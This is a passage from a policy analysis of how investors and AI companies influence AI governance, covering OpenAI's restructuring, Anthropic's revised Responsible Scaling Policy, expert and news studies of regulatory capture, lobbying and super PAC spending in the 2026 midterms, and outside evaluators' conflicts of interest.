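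### OpenAI and its investors

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 so that it would not have to produce a financial return. In 2019 they added a company that could take investment, with returns for its first investors limited to 100 times what they put in. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for the nonprofit to give up control of the company.

In 2025, SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. This is much stronger evidence of pressure than exists for most AI safety groups, because the condition was public and specified both the amount at stake and a deadline.

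The investors got part of what they wanted. Former employees, charities and others objected to the original plan, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California had powers over OpenAI as a charity. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would remain in control. The final arrangement, in October 2025, removed the limits on investors' returns and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the company and the right to appoint the company's board. Delaware's attorney general also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security.

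Emails made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its founders were discussing a profit-making structure in 2017, two years before Microsoft's first investment. They had concluded that advanced AI would cost far more than donors would give. OpenAI's leaders can therefore argue that investors did not change their minds, and that the purpose stayed the same while the means of paying for it changed. But an organisation that needs that much capital has to satisfy whoever can supply it. Transformer reported that OpenAI raised another $110 billion in February 2026, and that details of Amazon's $50 billion share could depend on OpenAI going public or developing artificial general intelligence.

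Outsiders will learn most from decisions in which safety conflicts with a large amount of revenue. The foundation can in principle replace directors who put profit first, but nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect. If the board delayed a profitable model because its safety committee objected, that would be good evidence that the nonprofit has real control. A long period without such a delay would be harder to interpret, because the models might have been safe enough to release.

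### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety. In 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it removed the promise to pause even if its rivals did not. It still promises to keep its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over them.

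Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its commitments would lead to legislation or an international treaty, but neither had happened. He argued that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, it would lose its ability to study the most advanced models and its credibility on their risks. Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a different reason for it, saying that the old commitments had created pressure in internal risk assessments to understate what models could do, while doing little for safety. He also thought that less ambitious goals would achieve more, as a runner may do better by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

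If staff felt pressure to play down a model's abilities because an honest assessment might stop development, as Karnofsky's first argument implies, then Anthropic's need to continue was already affecting its judgement of risk. One remedy is to remove that consequence. Another would have been to keep the promise and have outsiders do the assessment, although they would have faced some of the same pressure if Anthropic chose them.

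Kaplan's argument depends on how much safer the world would be if Anthropic alone stopped. Suppose three companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 5.9%, which falls to 4.0% if one company stops. If Anthropic continued, its research would have to cut the risk at all three companies from 2% to about 1.3% each to do as much good. But if the danger comes from a technology that somebody will build at about the same time whatever Anthropic does, stopping achieves almost nothing and even modest research is worthwhile. The disagreement is partly about which case is closer to the truth, and neither side can measure the probabilities.

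Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, accepted that Anthropic's reasoning made sense on its own terms but objected to the company saying it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone when it meant that it would not. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Khlaaf thought Anthropic had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots already do.

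People who share Anthropic's fears also criticised the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from it in September 2026, wrote that its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first," according to Fortune (2026). Two months later, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who builds dangerous technology because others will build it anyway has a duty to do everything possible to change that situation. He was unsure whether building it could be right at all.

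City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Anthropic responded to Coxon's criticism by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry." The company pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the document that sets out when to slow development, seven months after removing the unilateral commitment.

AI company leaders probably did not invent their concern about AI for investors. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points out that they were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that many experts with no ties to the industry agree with them. It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. But people can hold the same belief for years and still change what they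 are prepared to do about it, and the change in February was to promised conduct.

Anthropic does not always give way to financial pressure. In the same week that it dropped the promise, it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, even though the government was reportedly considering ending all its agreements with the company. However, losing government contracts would have meant losing some customers, whereas a pause could have made Anthropic lose its place among the leading AI companies and, with that, its ability to raise money.

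If Kaplan's explanation is right and Anthropic gave up the promise only because its rivals were free to continue, it should accept an equally strict obligation once a law or treaty binds them too, even one that would stop its most profitable model. If it then objected for new reasons, the competition would look more like an excuse. The remaining promise is harder to check, because Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is substantial. It could make the promise more credible by naming in advance the measurements that would count as a substantial lead and letting an outside body apply them.

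## Evidence on influence over AI policy

AI companies, their investors and their employees also try to influence the laws that might regulate them, though they don't all want the same laws. Critics accuse some of using safety rules to burden smaller competitors, and others of paying to prevent rules altogether. Both are accusations of capture, so both require evidence that policy changed and that an interested group caused the change.

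### What experts and news reports describe

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and other experts on AI policy. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry might influence American policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
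|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture, through research funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Status: officials defer to technical experts or admired executives | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
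| Information overload | 1 |

As examples of agenda-setting, the experts described companies telling officials that regulation would let China win an AI race, and companies publishing their own safety policies, which then became the starting point for regulation. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because they know them better than anyone in government does.

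Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured. Most feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One thought AI developers had not yet sold enough to need protection, a reason that no longer holds. The other said barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

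These interviews are evidence of what informed people believed in early 2024. Where the 15 experts agreed, they may have seen the same thing or read the same articles. None of them then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they had no shared idea of the public interest to measure capture against. A centre at RAND, a research organisation, did the work using gifts from RAND's supporters. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, which also funds many advocates of AI safety rules.

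Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead. They listed 27 "capture mechanisms", from lobbying to bribery, and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had assembled of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

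The results depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles but 3% of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, which probably removed simple mistakes, but another team might still reach different answers.

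Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. The list includes exaggerating what AI can do, complaining of unfair treatment and ignoring existing laws. Breaking copyright law may do serious harm, but it does not in itself change what any regulator wants. The list also includes governments that repeat industry's arguments, although a minister who says that rules slow innovation may have believed it for years.

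Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They nevertheless urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, and the public summary of the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* describes a "growing threat" to the rule of law. The lab's funders include the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative. The study is most useful as a list of tactics to look for, but it doesn't show whether any of them worked.

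### Comments on proposed AI rules

Public comments are closer to the decisions themselves. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from ten American federal agencies, using a language model to find the sources each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than other commenters' did.

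Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence overall, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control what regulators know.

But a count of citations may miss the most important information. A company that tests an unreleased model has knowledge that no outsider can cite, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that regulators find it hard not to defer to such expertise. Tran and colleagues also sorted commenters by type of organisation, not by funder. In their data, a charity that repeated its corporate donor's views, as the Florida utility's grantee did, would count as civil society.

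They also cite a study by Love, which examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discuss a well-resourced group's comment so that their rejection of it will stand up in court. Bertrand and colleagues found that agencies gave extra attention to companies whose grantees also commented, but this attention may have changed fewer rules than it seems to have.

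### Lobbyists and election spending

The number of federal lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry employed 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. The AI developers themselves still spent modest sums. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying across all issues in 2024.

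Election spending soon far exceeded these amounts. Much of it went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, about 14 times what OpenAI had spent on lobbying in 2024.

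A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, and later raised the total to $40 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Even with such a condition, a gift that pays for staff and advertising about AI policy can free other donations for campaigns.

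Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street financed Dream NYC, an ally of Public First. Guardrails Alliance, which aimed to make AI money a political liability, took donations from AI workers as well as teachers' unions. OpenAI's president and some of its staff were therefore funding opposing campaigns, so the term "industry money" poorly describes what any of them wanted.

Published totals differ because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and leading figures gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't have to name their donors. Gage instead counts money spent for or against candidates, and puts it at $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry. Stan gives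 a total of $79 million.

Some of the remaining money is hard to trace. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created corporations in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Where the money lost

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an opponent without gaining an ally.

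In November, the candidates backed by Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it had chosen. It spent the largest amount, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". By then, AI groups were avoiding close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

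Party explains these results better than money does. Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and the candidates Gage lists divide almost perfectly along party lines.

| Network and candidates | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, Democrats | 4 | 0 |
| Public First, Republicans | 1 | 4 |
| Leading the Future, Republicans in competitive races | 0 | 3 |

The two networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. Two groups hostile to the industry, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, boasted that all 11 of their targets had lost. But both groups counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. A national swing to the Democrats could explain the Republicans' defeats, but not that of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles.

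Win rates are a bad measure of influence because they include safe races. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that AI donors took as a model, advertised 86 victories in 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. According to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, crypto and AI groups together had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a declared winner by 4 November, having spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones.

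It is less clear how much voters' opinions of AI mattered. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centres helped shape important races. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right, since voters can care about data centres and still vote for their usual party.

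### What the losses imply

The evidence on AI policy fits poorly with the simple theory that whoever spends most gets the legislators they want. That theory had problems long before AI. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the cases, campaign contributions had either no statistically significant effect or an effect opposite to the one predicted. The researchers also asked why companies spent so little on influencing policy if it was for sale.

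The ballot measures are a better test of Stigler's theory, which relied on voters having to judge many issues at once. In a ballot measure about a data centre, the people who would live beside it vote on a single issue, and they voted against the industry in 40 of 41 such measures. The results also fit Olson's theory, because the neighbours of a data centre are a fairly small group with a lot at stake. A federal rule on testing AI models has no comparable group of local residents to oppose the industry.

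Spending that fails to win elections may still influence policy. White thinks crypto's power in Congress rests largely on legislators' fear of its money. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores may likewise decide not to write a bill about AI. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, whose holders will vote on AI laws in the new Congress and may feel grateful to the group or take its calls. Bores, however, told Sledge that the spending had helped to draw attention to AI.

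Researchers could test for gratitude by matching each safe-seat recipient with a member of the same party who had a similar record on technology and received nothing. If 60% of the recipients then voted to override state AI laws, compared with 45% of the others, the gap would suggest gratitude, though Leading the Future might have known which candidates already agreed with it. Public First also seems to have chosen candidates who already shared its views. It supported Bores and Scott Wiener, a California legislator, both of whom had written AI safety bills before the network existed.

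### Do companies use safety rules to burden rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. His accusation describes capture in Stigler's sense. *Law Proofing the Future* makes an academic case for the same worry, warning that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may expose it to capture instead.

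One test of the accusation is which companies the rules burden. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. Anthropic's annual revenue was then running at more than $5 billion, so the law applied to it. A start-up that builds products on another company's model has none of these duties. Amodei pointed to the threshold in his reply to Sacks, and added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

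A company's interest in a rule depends on its existing practices as well as its revenue, because a rule costs least to a company that already follows it. The former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected that large companies want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. SB 53 requires something like the safety policy that Anthropic already had. But Anthropic's most important rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had such policies too, so the law could hardly have given it much advantage over them.

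Fixed costs could still hurt the smallest companies above the threshold. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. This would put a growing challenger at a disadvantage, though 1% is unlikely to keep it out of a business in which training runs cost far more than compliance.

Anthropic's part in passing the law is also doubtful. It endorsed the bill about three weeks before the governor signed it, after the legislature had worked on it for months, and the law might well have passed without its support. That support is on record, but the company bears some of the law's costs itself. Sacks's accusation therefore meets none of Carpenter and Moss's three demands convincingly in the case of SB 53.

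Amodei's November 2026 proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* are more ambitious. They would require outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block dangerous training runs. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that Sacks again called this regulatory capture.

The waiting period would delay Anthropic but would not necessarily weaken its competitive position. If one company reaches the relevant stage 120 days before another and both must wait 90 days, the first continues on day 90 and the second on day 210, so the gap is still 120 days. Compulsory testing is a harder problem because it could become a real barrier if it covered small developers or if only a few evaluators could do it.

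The details Anthropic supported in a bill would be better evidence of its motives than its general support for testing. Sacks's explanation would be more plausible if Anthropic asked for a threshold low enough to catch small competitors whose models posed little danger. His explanation would look weak if the company accepted public funding of smaller companies' tests, or a threshold that covered only itself and a few comparable companies.

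The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks or his investment firm still held stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest. Accusations of capture can also be a lobbying tool. Wei and colleagues cite a study of Boston, where the claim that taxi companies had captured their regulator helped to justify looser rules for ride-hailing companies. An accuser's motive does not make the accusation false, but it is a reason to ask both sides for the same evidence.

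### Does industry money prevent rules?

Intent is easier to establish for the opposite accusation, because Leading the Future says openly that it wants lighter regulation. It is harder to show that the group changed policy and that the change was against the public interest.

The industry's most obvious attempt to influence AI policy failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Several large technology companies had favoured the moratorium. In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order gave the industry part of what the Senate had refused, but Trump and his adviser David Sacks already disliked such laws, so it is uncertain how much lobbying contributed.

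State legislation provides better candidates for evidence of influence. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, after OpenAI, Meta and many investors had opposed it. Newsom said he objected because the bill covered only the most expensive models, regardless of how they were used. Anthropic had also asked for amendments that would weaken the bill, and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company has therefore lobbied in both directions, which we would not expect from either accusation.

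New York's RAISE Act is the strongest case, because the bill changed measurably in the direction that industry wanted. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

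A critic would need to rule out another reason for the change. Companies that operate in both states save money if the two laws match, and a governor could reasonably want that without being pressured. Drafts and letters from the last months of 2025 might show whether a lobbyist or the governor's own staff proposed the lower fine. Even if a lobbyist proposed it, the capture would be weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, as long as New York is better off with the amended law than with none.

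There is better evidence so far that companies pay to prevent rules than that they use rules against rivals. Those who make the first accusation can point to a declared aim and at least one law that became weaker, the RAISE Act. They have not shown that election spending weakened it, since the act changed before the first AI-funded primary.

### Evaluators and compulsory testing

A law that requires outside testing would give evaluators customers. If five leading companies contributed the amounts that Koivula and Tlaie suggest, they would together pay between $50 million and $250 million a year, many times what Redwood spent in 2024. Evaluators therefore have both a principled reason and a potentially large financial reason to support such laws, so they combine the roles of Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers.

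Under its present rules, METR could not collect fees from companies legally required to hire a tester, but it could still benefit from a public fund or a legal right of access to models. Miles Brundage, lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, runs AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing but does not intend to carry out audits. He told Fortune in January 2026 that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that they more or less write their own rules.

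AVERI has less to gain from a new market than an auditor would, but its backers include Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on AI insurance and could profit if audits were required. AVERI has also accepted gifts from current and former employees of AI companies, excluding executives.

The order of events partly supports the evaluators. Most of them began testing models before there was any legal reward for it, when their employees could have earned much more at AI companies, so they are unlikely to have started for the fees. This is weaker evidence of how they will behave once they have large payrolls, which is when Michels would expect the worry about livelihoods to begin.

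Outside evaluators have gained little from AI policy so far. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. The final law only requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. If evaluators had captured AI policy in the state, the audit requirement would probably have survived.

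Legislators could reduce the conflict of interest by separating the people who design a testing requirement from those who earn money under it. For example, members of a standards committee could agree not to sell tests for three years. An evaluator that gave advice on those terms would be giving up income, which is more persuasive than a statement about its motives. The drawback is that the few people who understand the tests best might choose to sell them instead of joining the committee.

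### The September 2026 dispute over funding

In September 2026, the debate turned to who was funding its participants. Crozier, writing in the Washington Examiner, linked groups that warn about AI to Anthropic's allies. At the end of the month, Campaign Legal Center published an account that described OpenAI, Anthropic, and their leading figures and investors as one small group spending money to buy political influence.

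Anthropic's early investors finance many AI safety groups, but Anthropic cannot have bought opinions that people held before it existed. MIRI was warning about advanced AI more than ten years before Anthropic was founded in 2021, and Open Philanthropy was also making grants on the subject before then. Money from Anthropic's allies may still have made those opinions much more prominent, as the bank's grants did in the example of the housing charities.

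Campaign Legal Center's total, which adds Andreessen's money to Amodei's, is useful for judging whether a few rich people dominate the debate. It doesn't show which policy the money supports, because the two were paying for opposite sides.

Advocacy groups that support lighter regulation face similar questions. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the directors of one such group, Innovation Council Action, include executives at Sacks's investment firm. The publications that report such ties also have backers.

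| Source | What it reported | Its own backers or ties |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | Anthropic's allies support groups that warn about AI | Belongs to a media company owned by the conservative billionaire Philip Anschutz |
| Campaign Legal Center | AI companies and leading figures gave over $180 million to political groups | A nonprofit that campaigns for tighter rules on political money |
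| Irwin and colleagues | Executives at Sacks's firm help to direct an advocacy group | Write for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving |
| Gage | Which donors and factions paid for which candidates | Runs the Higher Ground Institute, connected to an investor in technology for Democratic campaigns |
| White | Most money in competitive races backed losers | Sells memberships to readers |

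These ties may influence which stories each publication pursues. They matter less for a figure that anyone can check against the same federal filings, and White's count of lost races does not depend on who pays for her newsletter. But the filings have gaps on both sides. Nonprofits such as Public First Action can usually keep their donors' names private, and the public knows of Anthropic's gifts because Anthropic announced them. The Delaware corporations make it harder to see where Leading the Future's money went. Until both kinds of payment appear in the public record, each side can accuse the other, with some justification, of hiding its backers.
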